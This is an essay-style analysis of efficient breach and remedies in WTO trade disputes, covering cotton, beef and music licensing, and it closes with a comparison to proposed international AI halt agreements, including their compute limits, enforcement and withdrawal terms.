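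Pauwelyn would accept a liability rule in some cases. If a treaty can change only with every party's consent, each one can hold out for more than its loss. The EU might offer full compensation for keeping its hormone ban and still fail to get agreement. Negotiators also cannot foresee every future problem, and some governments may refuse to join a treaty, or may leave it, if they cannot get out of a particular duty. But a liability rule needs a trusted body to set the price and some means of making the violator pay it. Investment treaties come closest to meeting these conditions. Under them, a government may keep property it has taken from a foreign investor and pay what a tribunal awards, and national courts can enforce the award.

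Other circumstances call for stronger protection than a property rule. A ban on any sale may make sense if a transfer would do enormous harm to third parties, if people think it wrong to put a price on the right, or if governments want to stop themselves from giving in to later temptation or pressure. Pauwelyn warns that these stronger duties are often harder to enforce. When a government abuses its own citizens, for example, no other state may be directly harmed, and few want to take on the burden of intervening. States that are not directly injured can demand that the abuse stop, but their right to take countermeasures is disputed.

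A treaty can also combine the different kinds of protection. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited certain countries' greenhouse gas emissions and let them trade allowances. A country could emit more if it bought allowances from another, but no country could pay to raise the total limit. The design made sense because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so the seller's reduction could exactly offset the buyer's extra emissions.

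### Music and beef

Pauwelyn wrote in 2006 that no government that won a WTO case had yet been content to accept trade compensation or retaliation as the final outcome, because the injured industry usually gets none of the benefit. The later settlements over cotton and beef show that governments can partly avoid this problem by choosing who benefits.

In an earlier dispute, over a music licensing exemption in Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act, the United States had already agreed to compensate the injured industry. In June 2003 it agreed to pay $3.3 million to the European composers' fund. The sum covered the three years from 21 December 2001 to 20 December 2004 and was three times the arbitrators' estimate of the yearly loss.

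The two sides called the deal temporary, which fits Jackson's view that money could not replace compliance. But Congress did not repeal the exemption when the three years ended, and no later payment is on record. Under a liability rule, the United States would have had to keep paying for as long as it kept the exemption. Because the EU did not retaliate, the United States kept the exemption at no further cost.

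In the beef settlement, the EU offered market access rather than cash. The EU lost the hormones case in 1998, and the following year the United States began charging retaliatory tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year. In May 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would let in 20,000 tonnes of high-quality beef a year duty-free, rising to 45,000 tonnes from August 2012, and that the United States would remove its tariffs in stages. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, so the quota covered only beef from untreated cattle.

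Because of the most-favoured-nation rule, other countries' exporters could also use the quota, and suppliers such as Australia and Uruguay took a growing share. In 2019 the EU therefore agreed to reserve part of the quota for American beef, starting at 18,500 tonnes in 2020 and rising to 35,000 tonnes over seven years. The EU had no fixed deadline for ending the ban.

The legal position was less clear than in the music case. The EU had revised its ban in 2003 and argued that the new version complied with WTO rules, but in October 2008 the Appellate Body could not decide whether it did. The United States may have accepted the quota partly because it was unsure of winning again. The quota benefited ranchers who raised cattle without hormones, while those who used hormones were still shut out of the European market.

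The winning government agreed to the terms of all these settlements, including the one over cotton, so none of them shows that a loser has a right to pay and keep breaking the rules without the winner's consent. They look more like sales under a property rule, with the arbitrators' figures as a guide to the price. The United States also could not make Antigua accept its offers, although it lost little when Antigua refused.

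### Who can release the violator

A government can give up only its own rights. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, consent makes an act lawful only in relation to the state that gives it. If a violator owes the same duty to several states, paying one for its consent therefore doesn't release the violator from its duty to the others.

Some treaties with many members work as a set of separate obligations between pairs of members. Every party to the convention on diplomatic relations has to protect foreign embassies, but it owes protection of the Japanese embassy only to Japan. If it fails to protect that embassy and Japan accepts compensation, no other government has lost anything it was owed.

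Under a disarmament treaty, each country gives up weapons because all the others do the same. If one secretly rearms, every other party is less safe and has reason to reconsider its own promise. Lawyers call such duties interdependent. Under Article 42 of the Commission's articles, violating such a duty injures every other party if it radically changes their position as to further performance. Each of them can then demand that the violator stop. Paying one country cannot cancel the others' claims or make them safer. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach also allows every other party to suspend its own performance.

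Pauwelyn uses the wider term "collective obligations", which also covers many human rights and environmental duties. A government that abuses its own citizens breaks a promise to all the other parties, but they may have no reason to do the same. Like disarmament duties, these duties cannot be set aside by a private deal between two parties, because the right belongs to the whole group.

Pauwelyn treats WTO duties as two-sided bargains, because trade takes place between particular countries and a member can withdraw a concession from one country without withdrawing it from the others. The trade lawyer Chi Carmody argued in 2006 that WTO duties are mainly collective, because they protect expectations all members share about how governments will behave.

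The remedies fit Pauwelyn's account better. The cotton arbitrators counted only Brazil's losses, and only Brazil received permission to retaliate. Carmody's account fits some of the rules. The most-favoured-nation rule extends each concession to all members. A GATT panel held in 1987 that the rule against discriminatory taxes on imports protects conditions of competition, so a government can break it without reducing anyone's exports. Jackson relies on that ruling to show that the rules serve traders everywhere as well as the governments in a dispute.

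Even if Carmody is right, most WTO duties are not interdependent the way disarmament duties are. When the United States kept its cotton subsidies, other members lost sales and income, but they did not have to abandon their own commitments to stay safe. Most went on trading under the same rules. This is one reason the system can survive a long violation that one injured member has agreed to tolerate.

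Neither Pauwelyn's view nor Carmody's would let Brazil sell the African producers' rights. In Pauwelyn's view, Brazil could release the United States from what it owed Brazil, but Benin and Chad would keep their own rights. In Carmody's view, Brazil could drop its complaint but could not make the subsidies lawful, even between Brazil and the United States, because the United States owed the duty to all WTO members.

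Article 3.5 of the DSU further limits such deals by requiring any solution to be consistent with the agreements and not to take away any other member's benefits. Two governments therefore cannot lawfully agree to keep a measure that violates a third member's rights, even if WTO duties are bilateral. Other members may question a settlement in the DSB, but they would have to bring their own case to get a ruling. Benin and Chad would have had to do so to challenge the subsidies that the United States kept while paying Brazil.

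## The case for efficient breach, premise by premise

Schwartz and Sykes have a weak case that the treaty gives governments a choice, but they also make an economic argument that does not depend on the text. They think governments do better under rules that let them break some promises if they pay compensation, an idea that comes from contract law.

Suppose a workshop agrees to build a machine for $100,000. The buyer expects to earn $120,000 with it, a gain of $20,000. Then the price of steel jumps, and the machine would cost $150,000 to build. If the workshop keeps its promise, it loses $50,000 and the buyer gains $20,000. If it breaks the contract and pays the buyer $20,000, the buyer is just as well off and the workshop loses $30,000 less. Economists call this an efficient breach. The legal term for the payment is expectation damages, because it gives the buyer the gain they expected.

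The same damages give the workshop a reason to build the machine when it is worth building. If the cost had risen only to $110,000, the workshop would have lost $10,000 by building the machine and $20,000 in damages by refusing.

A court could instead order the workshop to build the machine whatever it cost. The workshop would then offer the buyer between $20,000 and $50,000 to release it from the contract, and the machine would still not get built. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, damages are a liability rule and the court order is a property rule. The choice between them matters when bargaining is difficult or the court misjudges the buyer's loss.

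Suppose that country A has promised country B to keep its tariff on steel low. A recession comes, and a higher tariff would be worth $80 million a year to A and cost B $50 million. If A raises the tariff and pays B $50 million, B has lost nothing and A is $30 million ahead. If the higher tariff had been worth only $40 million to A, A would have kept its promise.

### The argument

Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, apply this reasoning to trade, and Posner and Sykes extend it to international law in general. The argument has four premises:

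1. Governments cannot foresee every shock when they sign a treaty, so some duties will end up costing one government more than they are worth to the others.
2. Renegotiation is an unreliable way out, because in a treaty with many members each one can hold out for a larger share of the gain.
3. A government that has to bear a cost equal to the harm it causes will break a promise only when it gains more than the others lose.
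4. The WTO sets roughly this price, because it limits retaliation to the harm.

Schwartz and Sykes also conclude from the history of the GATT that governments created the WTO's sanctions mainly to lower the penalty for a violation, by having an arbitrator limit the amount of retaliation. Under the GATT, the losing government could block any authorization to retaliate, and the members authorized retaliation only once. Yet flagrant cheating was rare, and average tariffs in the developed world fell from nearly 50% in 1947 to about 5%. By the late 1980s, however, the United States was increasingly threatening retaliation under Section 301, and a 1988 amendment could require it to act before a GATT panel had finished its work. The United States also decided for itself how much retaliation was fair.

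The limit protects violators, but the same reform also took away the loser's power to block retaliation. This strengthened the threat of retaliation from any country that had never dared to retaliate without the GATT's approval, so the reform as a whole is weak evidence that governments wanted violations to carry a lighter penalty.

### Whose gains and losses count

The premise that some duties turn out to be wasteful is plausible. Posner and Sykes imagine a town in Tonga that tightens its building code after a fire and overlooks WTO procedures for technical regulations. No foreign exporter is likely to notice, and following every step would cost more than anyone would gain from it. Their more serious example is Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. Europe could have renegotiated its tariff on beef, but a higher tariff on all beef would not have the same effect as a ban on one kind. Posner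 and Sykes think it conceivable that European officials gained more from the ban than officials abroad lost.

The theory compares outcomes for officials because it measures welfare by political support, which Schwartz and Sykes define as "votes, campaign contributions, graft, as the case may be". On this measure, a tariff that costs shoppers a lot and helps a well-organized industry a little can be an efficient breach, since shoppers seldom punish the government for it. Schwartz and Sykes accept that producers have more political influence than consumers.

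This is a reasonable explanation of what governments agree to, because politicians rarely sign treaties that hurt them politically, but it is a much weaker reason for anyone else to welcome a breach. Posner and Sykes also mention that a trade agreement may serve another purpose. A government may want to discourage investment in an industry that has no future, but investors expect it to give in and protect the industry when a crisis comes. A treaty with a substantial penalty can convince them that the government will refuse. A treaty with that purpose should withstand a surge of lobbying, and letting the government pay compensation instead of complying would defeat that purpose. Posner and Sykes doubt that this purpose explains much of trade law, since most trade agreements contain escape clauses.

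### Bargaining with many governments

The WTO had 144 members when Schwartz and Sykes wrote. Because of the most-favoured-nation rule, a government that needed consent to withdraw a trade concession might have to persuade dozens of them. Each could demand as much as possible of the government's gain. This hold-up problem explains why Article XXVIII of the GATT lets a government raise a tariff ceiling even if talks about compensation fail.

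The problem is much smaller after a WTO ruling, because only the governments that brought the case can retaliate. The United States and Brazil took 11 weeks in spring 2010 to settle on terms. *Breach, Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Staiger, 2009) cites a finding that governments resolve two-thirds of WTO disputes before a final ruling.

But the cotton talks were manageable partly because they left out most of the countries whose growers had lost money. If the United States had needed the consent of every cotton-exporting country, some might well have held out. A violator can avoid the hold-up problem by dealing only with governments that can retaliate, but then its payment does not cover the harm to everyone else.

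### A price equal to the harm

Other governments usually cannot tell which breaches are wasteful, because only the violator knows what a breach is worth to it. If they could tell, Posner and Sykes write, they could punish the wasteful ones as harshly as they liked and ignore the rest. Compensation equal to the harm does not require that knowledge. The arbitrator has to estimate only the victim's loss, and the violator decides whether its own gain is larger.

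The price has to be higher when some violations escape notice. Posner and Sykes give the example of a treaty that limits fishing in the open ocean, where illegal catches are hard to detect. If other states catch one violation in three and charge only the harm it did, a cheat can expect to pay a third of the harm on average. The price for each detected violation should therefore be three times the harm:

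price = harm ÷ probability of detection

If each violation does $10 million of harm and only one in three is detected, a penalty of $30 million makes the expected cost of a violation equal to the harm. Posner and Sykes call this a first approximation. Using it requires estimating how many violations go unnoticed, and the victim must be able to impose a penalty several times its own loss. WTO arbitrators do not multiply penalties this way. The need to do so is usually small in trade, because tariffs and farm laws are public.

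Even when a violation is obvious, the violator may pay nothing for years because of the "free pass" for harm done before the compliance deadline. Suppose a measure is worth $40 million a year to A and costs B $50 million a year. By the theory's standard, A should not adopt it. But A can keep it through three years of litigation and then repeal it, having gained $120 million while B lost $150 million.

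Schwartz and Sykes defend the free pass on the ground that litigation clarifies the rules, as Grossman and Sykes later did. They add that negotiators sometimes leave duties vague on purpose. This is a fair defence of the free pass before a ruling, if the duty was unclear. It does not explain why the loser owes nothing during the months it then has to comply, when the question is settled. Nine years later, Posner and Sykes were less confident. They had "no sure answer" to the puzzle and conceded that a government may owe too little for a breach at first, but they suspected that letting governments retaliate before a ruling would be worse.

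A price equal to the immediate harm can also be too low. If B's companies have built factories to serve A's market, A can threaten to break its promise to extract concessions. Posner and Sykes accept that B may then need a stronger remedy than withdrawing its own promises.

Even if the sanction for a breach is set at the right level, the victims may receive nothing. In the contract example, the buyer gets the money, so nobody is worse off. Posner and Sykes use a looser standard, under which a rule is efficient if the states that gain could compensate those that lose, whether or not they do. When B retaliates, its government may win back political support by protecting some other industry, and on Schwartz and Sykes's measure that can count as compensation. But B's steel exporters have still lost their sales. Countries that never sued get no such political benefit, and the violator has no reason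 to consider their losses.

### Retaliation as a price

*Remedies in the WTO* (Bagwell 2007) compares two theories of what retaliation is for. In the compliance theory, retaliation is a threat meant to stop violations, and the ideal threat would be so severe that no government ever tested it. In the efficient-breach theory, retaliation is what a government accepts in exchange for deviating from the rules when it gains enough by doing so. Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, seemed to hold the compliance theory in 1991, when he said that "a kind of balance of terror" was holding back protectionism.

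Bagwell thinks the limit on retaliation, which must be equivalent to the harm, is hard to explain if retaliation is meant only to induce compliance. WTO rules also allow retaliation up to the same limit in non-violation cases, where the losing member has no duty to change its measure.

Posner and Sykes offer another explanation for the limit on retaliation. Retaliation can be tempting because it lets a government reward its own industries with protection. If the target thinks the retaliation is excessive, it may retaliate in turn. Governments that wanted full compliance could still agree to a limit to prevent this escalation. In the bananas case, and later in the cotton case, the arbitrators refused to raise the permitted amount as a way to induce compliance. Schwartz and Sykes read the refusal as support for a liability rule, but it fits a policy of mild pressure equally well.

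The compliance record is inconclusive. Bagwell cites a study of 63 disputes that complainants had won by September 2005. The loser had failed to comply, or the two sides disagreed about whether it had complied, in only ten. That may be because efficient breaches are rare, or because governments comply for reasons that have little to do with the compensation they would otherwise owe.

In Bagwell's own analysis, when a large country raises a tariff, it buys less from abroad, so foreign exporters have to accept a lower price. This improves the country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) at the expense of its partners. On this theory, governments sign trade agreements to stop doing this to one another.

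If A breaks the agreement and B responds with an equivalent tariff, B's terms of trade return to where they were, so B is better off than if it had done nothing. But both tariffs are now higher, and the two countries trade less than they agreed to, so B can still end up worse off than before the breach. Bagwell concludes that equivalent retaliation permits some inefficient breaches, in which B loses more than A gains. In theory, B could make up its loss by retaliating more than equivalently, especially against a large violation. But Bagwell thinks the right amount would be too hard to measure, finds that the current system works fairly well overall, and suggests encouraging monetary compensation.

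The waste in retaliation also supports the opposite conclusion, that victims should get less than full compensation. In the steel example, suppose B's retaliatory tariffs cost A $50 million a year, as much as the steel tariff costs B, but bring B only $30 million because they reduce trade that benefited both countries. A still raises its steel tariff, since it gains $80 million. B is left $20 million short, but the two countries together are $10 million ahead. At the same ratio, retaliation that made B whole would cost A about $83 million. A would then keep its promise, and the joint gain of $10 million would disappear.

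Beshkar's *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements* reaches this result in a formal model. The government that wants to raise a tariff knows how much political pressure it is under, while the arbitrator has only imperfect evidence. The best agreement uses just enough retaliation to stop governments from exaggerating the pressure, and this amount is less than the victim's loss. A property rule performs worse because the victim would not consent to the tariff for less than full compensation, and there would be too much retaliation.

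If Beshkar is right, the best trade agreement leaves the victim of a breach worse off. The theory then loses much of the appeal it has in the contract example, where the buyer had no reason to complain. Cash compensation would largely restore that appeal, since a payment moves value from one country to another and destroys little of it. Posner and Sykes call money the ideal remedy, but no one can make a WTO member pay it.

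Small countries have a further problem because their tariffs hurt their own consumers more than A's exporters. Posner and Sykes reply that a large country would not have signed an agreement with a small one for nothing. Either the small country gave something valuable, such as protection for foreign patents, and can take it back, or the large country's concessions were a gift. They admit that a powerful country may prevent retaliation by threatening to cut aid, but they think the small country still gains from the relationship overall.

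The United States has paid nothing for its gambling restrictions, though the theory requires the violator to bear the cost of the harm. This is so even if Antigua may well be better off inside the WTO than outside it. Antigua's case is not unusual. Bagwell reports that in disputes up to June 2003, developing countries had not retaliated even when the loser failed to comply.

Mexico has proposed letting governments sell their retaliation rights. A small country could then offer its right to a larger one able to use it, and the violator might itself prefer to pay the small country. Bagwell sees this as a possible advantage, but recommends more study before changing the rules, because the other effects are poorly understood.

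### When a strict duty works better

In *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, the economists Maggi and Staiger (2011) ask when two governments would want a liability rule. In their model, one government imports a product and chooses between free trade and protection. Protection costs the exporting country a known amount. When the governments sign the agreement, neither knows how much the importer would gain from protection. Both find out later, but a court cannot verify the gain, so they cannot write an agreement that allows protection only when the gain is large enough.

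Payments between the governments waste value in this model because countries usually compensate each other through tariffs. Maggi and Staiger cite an estimate that each job saved by special import protection costs American consumers more than six times a manufacturing worker's yearly pay.

The agreement can forbid protection, leave the importer free to protect, or allow protection for a set payment. Forbidding protection and freely allowing it are both property rules, since each gives one side a right that only that side can sell. Allowing protection for a set payment is a liability rule.

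A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on uncertainty. Protection costs the exporter $60 million, and each dollar the importer pays in compensation costs it another 50 cents. The importer's gain from protection has two possible values, each equally likely. The table shows the average joint gain or loss compared with free trade if the governments do not renegotiate.

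| Rule | Importer gains $50 million or $70 million | Importer gains $10 million or $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Protection forbidden | 0 | 0 |
| Protection freely allowed | 0 | +$45 million |
| Allowed for $10 million | −$5 million | +$67.5 million |
| Allowed for $40 million | −$5 million | +$60 million |
| Allowed for $60 million, the full harm | 0 | +$55 million |

When the importer's possible gains from protection are close together, the right policy is only slightly better than the wrong one, and the waste in the payments outweighs the benefit of choosing between them. A price of $60 million does no damage in this case only because the importer never pays it. When the possible gains are far apart, it is valuable to have protection when the gain is high and free trade when it is low, and a liability rule achieves this. The lowest price in the table then does best, because it is high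 enough to discourage protection when the importer would gain only $10 million and wastes the least when the importer pays.

Maggi and Staiger prove more general versions of these results, allowing for renegotiation. They show that a property rule is best when uncertainty is small enough, and a liability rule with a payment below the full harm is best when uncertainty is large enough.

They also find that obstacles to renegotiation favour the property rule. This contradicts a standard conclusion in law and economics and undercuts Schwartz and Sykes's use of the hold-up problem. In the model, governments never renegotiate a property rule if it was the best choice to begin with, so the difficulty of renegotiating does not matter. A liability rule, however, sometimes needs a further deal to work well. Suppose the importer must pay $10 million for protection, and its gain turns out to be $20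 million. After the wasted $5 million, it would come out $5 million ahead, and the exporter would lose $50 million. Both would prefer that the exporter paid the importer $15 million to keep trade free. If such deals are too hard to make, the liability rule loses some of its value.

The result depends on payments being wasteful. Maggi and Staiger note that if governments could transfer money without loss, obstacles to bargaining would favour a liability rule with full compensation, as the standard theory holds. They count only two WTO disputes that ended in cash payments, over music copyright and cotton. Efficient breach therefore works best with a form of payment that governments almost never use. The cotton dispute shows that governments can pay cash, but also why they rarely do, since a majority of the US House voted to stop the payments within a year.

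Maggi and Staiger suggest that their theory may explain why WTO rules ban export subsidies outright but treat production subsidies more flexibly. Exporting industries usually put less pressure on governments than industries threatened by imports, so rules on export subsidies have less uncertainty to allow for. The cotton dispute fits this only in part. The United States repealed Step 2, a banned subsidy, and kept its production subsidies, but American cotton growers export much of their crop and have a great deal of political influence.

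Beshkar finds that a property rule is never the best way to let a government escape a duty, while in Maggi and Staiger's model it sometimes is. One reason is that Beshkar lets governments choose any level of tariff and assumes that only the violator knows how much pressure it is under. Maggi and Staiger's 2009 version adds a court that receives some evidence about the importer's gain. The more accurate the court is, the stronger the case for a property rule, because the court can permit protection when it is worth having and forbid it otherwise. Whether economic theory supports paying instead of complying therefore depends on how uncertain the future is, how wasteful the payments are and how much a court can find out.

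### Reputation and respect for the rules

Schwartz and Sykes agree with Pauwelyn that a government loses trust when it breaks its word. In 2002 they used this to explain why governments mostly obeyed the GATT without formal sanctions. They expected a violator to get worse terms in later negotiations, perhaps on security as well as trade. In 2011 Posner and Sykes largely dismissed the role of reputation for open democracies such as the United States, because other governments can read these countries' statutes and their politicians' speeches, and so learn little new from a past violation.

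Sykes co-wrote both papers, but their positions are hard to reconcile. If a violation seriously damages trust, a country that breaches loses trust and also faces retaliation equal to the harm. The combined penalty is then too high and deters some efficient breaches. If violations don't seriously damage trust, one of the main explanations for the GATT's success is much weaker.

Posner and Sykes add that a government can protect its reputation by making clear that compliance has become too burdensome and that it is willing to accept the consequences. They admit that this is difficult when others cannot check the claim.

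They give a similar answer to the worry that violations teach other governments to disregard the law. In their view, only opportunistic violations undermine cooperation, and governments would sign fewer treaties if they had to comply even when it was wasteful. But their case for setting a price starts from the fact that outsiders often cannot tell an efficient breach from an opportunistic one. Payment could help outsiders tell the difference, because a government that willingly pays for all the harm it causes shows that its gain exceeds that harm. Paying for only a small part of the harm, or none of it, is little evidence of this.

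### Was the cotton breach efficient?

To call the US cotton violation efficient, one would have to know what the subsidies were worth to the United States and what they cost everyone else, including the cost of the dispute. The arbitrators estimated only some of this. Their figure of $2.9 billion for losses to growers outside the United States leaves out the gains to mills and shoppers from cheap cotton.

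Those benefits were large. In the simplest version of Grossman and Sykes's formula, a lower price helps any country that uses more cotton than it grows. Countries outside the United States together used more than they grew and imported the difference from the United States, so a lower price was a net gain for them as a group. Brazil and the West African producers lost, but countries that imported cotton for their textile industries gained more. Bagwell argues on related grounds that WTO limits on subsidies are too strict. However, Grossman and Sykes's formula counts a dollar lost by a farmer in Benin the same as a dollar saved by a textile mill.

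This does not make the breach efficient, because the United States was probably losing money on it. Some of what taxpayers spent went to foreign buyers as cheaper cotton, and some paid for growing cotton in the United States that farmers elsewhere could have grown for less. Unless the programmes corrected some other market failure, American growers gained less than taxpayers paid, and the world as a whole was poorer. The United States had no net financial gain from which to compensate anyone.

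The breach may still have been efficient in Schwartz and Sykes's political sense, but nobody has measured how much the programmes were worth to American politicians or how much they hurt politicians abroad. The payments suggest only that keeping the programmes and avoiding retaliation was worth at least $147.3 million a year to the administration. That amount covered about 5% of the estimated loss to foreign growers and none of the harm before April 2010, so the United States never had to decide whether the programmes were worth compensating growers in full.

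The American cotton growers who benefited did not have to decide whether the programmes were worth the payments to Brazil either. In 2011 Jeff Flake proposed taking the money for Brazil out of payments to those growers, which would have been a better test. If they had accepted the charge to keep the programmes, that would have been some evidence that they gained more than Brazil's growers lost.

It is also doubtful that an unforeseen shock had made compliance too burdensome. Low cotton prices around 2000 may have been such a shock, but Congress renewed the payments in 2008, kept them when high prices meant they paid out little, and ended the counter-cyclical payments for cotton only in the next farm law. The delay seems to have resulted more from the timetable for farm laws than from compliance suddenly becoming harder. Schwartz and Sykes would count the difficulty of passing a law as a real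 political burden, but on that view almost any violation that a legislature is slow to end could count as efficient.

The payment is easier to defend as an alternative to retaliation. Once the United States had decided to keep the subsidies, cash for Brazil's cotton sector wasted less than Brazilian tariffs on $561 million of American goods would have. This is true whether or not the violation was worth committing.

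## What proposed AI halt agreements say about violation and exit

When the United States kept its cotton subsidies, Brazil could retaliate only up to an amount that arbitrators had based on the harm. Researchers' proposals for halting AI development do not cap the response to a violation in this way, and none sets a price for exceeding the limits.

An AI halt obligation is a treaty duty to stop, or not begin, specified kinds of AI training. It could apply immediately, or only when the parties declare that AI has reached an agreed level of capability. No such treaty is in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) described efforts to reach one as "still in very early stages".

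### The limits a party would accept

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This US group wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at everything) until someone can build it safely.

Article IV of the draft agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure a run's size. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that figure by mid-2025. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

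Each party would also have to keep every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let a state build the same AI with fewer chips.

These limits apply from the start because Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If monitoring of a permitted run reveals worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body can also order a pause until it considers the run safe.

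Two papers from July 2026 address parts of this subject. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a similar limit on computing power, and asks how that agreement should end. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which technical measures could detect and stop violations.

### Who decides that a party broke the halt

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.

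The Council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of a violation. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself, or a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site on its territory, which also requires consensus. Under the WTO's reverse consensus rule, an accused member has no such veto.

Article XII lets any party act on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. The accuser would not have to prove intent, because Article II presumes that unauthorized development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence.

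Finke names no body to rule on violations. Koopmanschap and Barten's paper doesn't cover disputes or penalties, but it examines how much evidence a government could obtain. They judge that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites.

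### What follows a violation

If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips, and destroying hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

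Under the draft, these actions must be necessary to prevent the dangerous activity and proportionate to that aim, and a government may not use them to seize territory or change a regime. The government must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation.

In the AI draft, a "proportionate" response is whatever it takes to stop the activity, while trade law judges proportionality by the harm done. A WTO member can also accept retaliation indefinitely and keep the disputed measure. Under the AI draft, Protective Actions end only when the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the acting government decides that the threat is over.

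Finke assumes much weaker enforcement, through sanctions or a referral to the Security Council. With enforcement that weak, a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. Finke also mentions a stronger design, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt training by withholding them.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power to a monitored facility as a last resort. Any hidden chips that inspectors find would be monitored or dismantled. The paper compares eight proposals, including the one by Scher and colleagues, and four of the eight contain some form of kill switch.

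### Where money appears

In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the articles on training, disputes, enforcement and withdrawal set no fee for exceeding the limits. Other parts of the proposal do involve money. Executive Council members pay for the agreement's regular budget, and governments may buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities. If the US government took chips for public use, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. The commentary also suggests that states could pay whistleblowers, but warns that this might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

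Most of these payments reward people for helping to enforce the halt. The draft also requires each party to punish people and organizations that carry out banned research. It sets no amounts, but the commentary cites the fines and prison terms in a 1946 US law on nuclear secrets. A researcher or company would pay such a fine, and the state would still have a duty to prevent the research.

Finke's recommended terms also contain no payments. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, which sort the measures from all eight proposals, list none either, but this is weak evidence about the proposals because the paper does not cover penalties.

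### Terms of withdrawal

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, wording taken from arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either place its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

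Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they could readily find in earlier treaties. They have in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its programme despite UN sanctions. Their commentary lists stronger barriers that the draft leaves out, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They also say that a departing state that wants to avoid Protective Actions would have to negotiate separately with the governments concerned, but they don't suggest what the state could offer them.

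Finke's agreement would last five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke chose four months because it is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up and began building, the parties would have time to leave and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues use their longer notice period to make sure the departing state cannot train dangerous AI. Both periods have precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires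 12, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would omit the right to withdraw. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then generally allow a party to leave only with the consent of all parties, unless they had intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might count as such a change.

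Neither proposal would require a departing state to compensate the others, whereas the WTO's services agreement required this of the United States when it withdrew its gambling commitment. Finke does not say what should happen if the other parties consider a withdrawal unjustified.

### How the drafts protect the duty

Calabresi and Melamed's categories show who, if anyone, could release a state from the limit.

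| Situation | Whose consent would permit the training | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: training above the limit | The United States and China together | Property rule |
| Scher and colleagues: a private deal between a violator and one other party | Nobody's | Inalienability |
| Finke: training above the limit during the agreement | The parties', jointly | Property rule |
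| Finke: training after a valid withdrawal | None needed | The duty has ended |

No situation in the table falls under a liability rule, because no arbitrator sets a sum that a state can pay to train without the others' consent. Sanctions penalize a state, but nobody fixes their severity in advance, and the state still has to stop training.

The property rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues is unusual because two countries can release a state from a duty it owes to every party. The United States and China can raise the training limit or amend the agreement, while the others may only make recommendations. The Council can also let the technical body authorize larger runs for purposes its director considers safe, such as medical technology. The draft ties these powers to safety and to the agreement's purpose, so it does not recognize payment as a reason to use them. But it provides no court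 to review the Council's reasons for consenting.

### A price for exporting chips

The United States has eased one existing restriction on AI in exchange for money. It limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 it barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there. It lifted the ban after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales of this kind to China. Late that year it also allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

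The two sides bargained over the second figure. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's CEO, told lawmakers in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50%. Huang offered 15%, Trump decided on 25%, and Huang accepted (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

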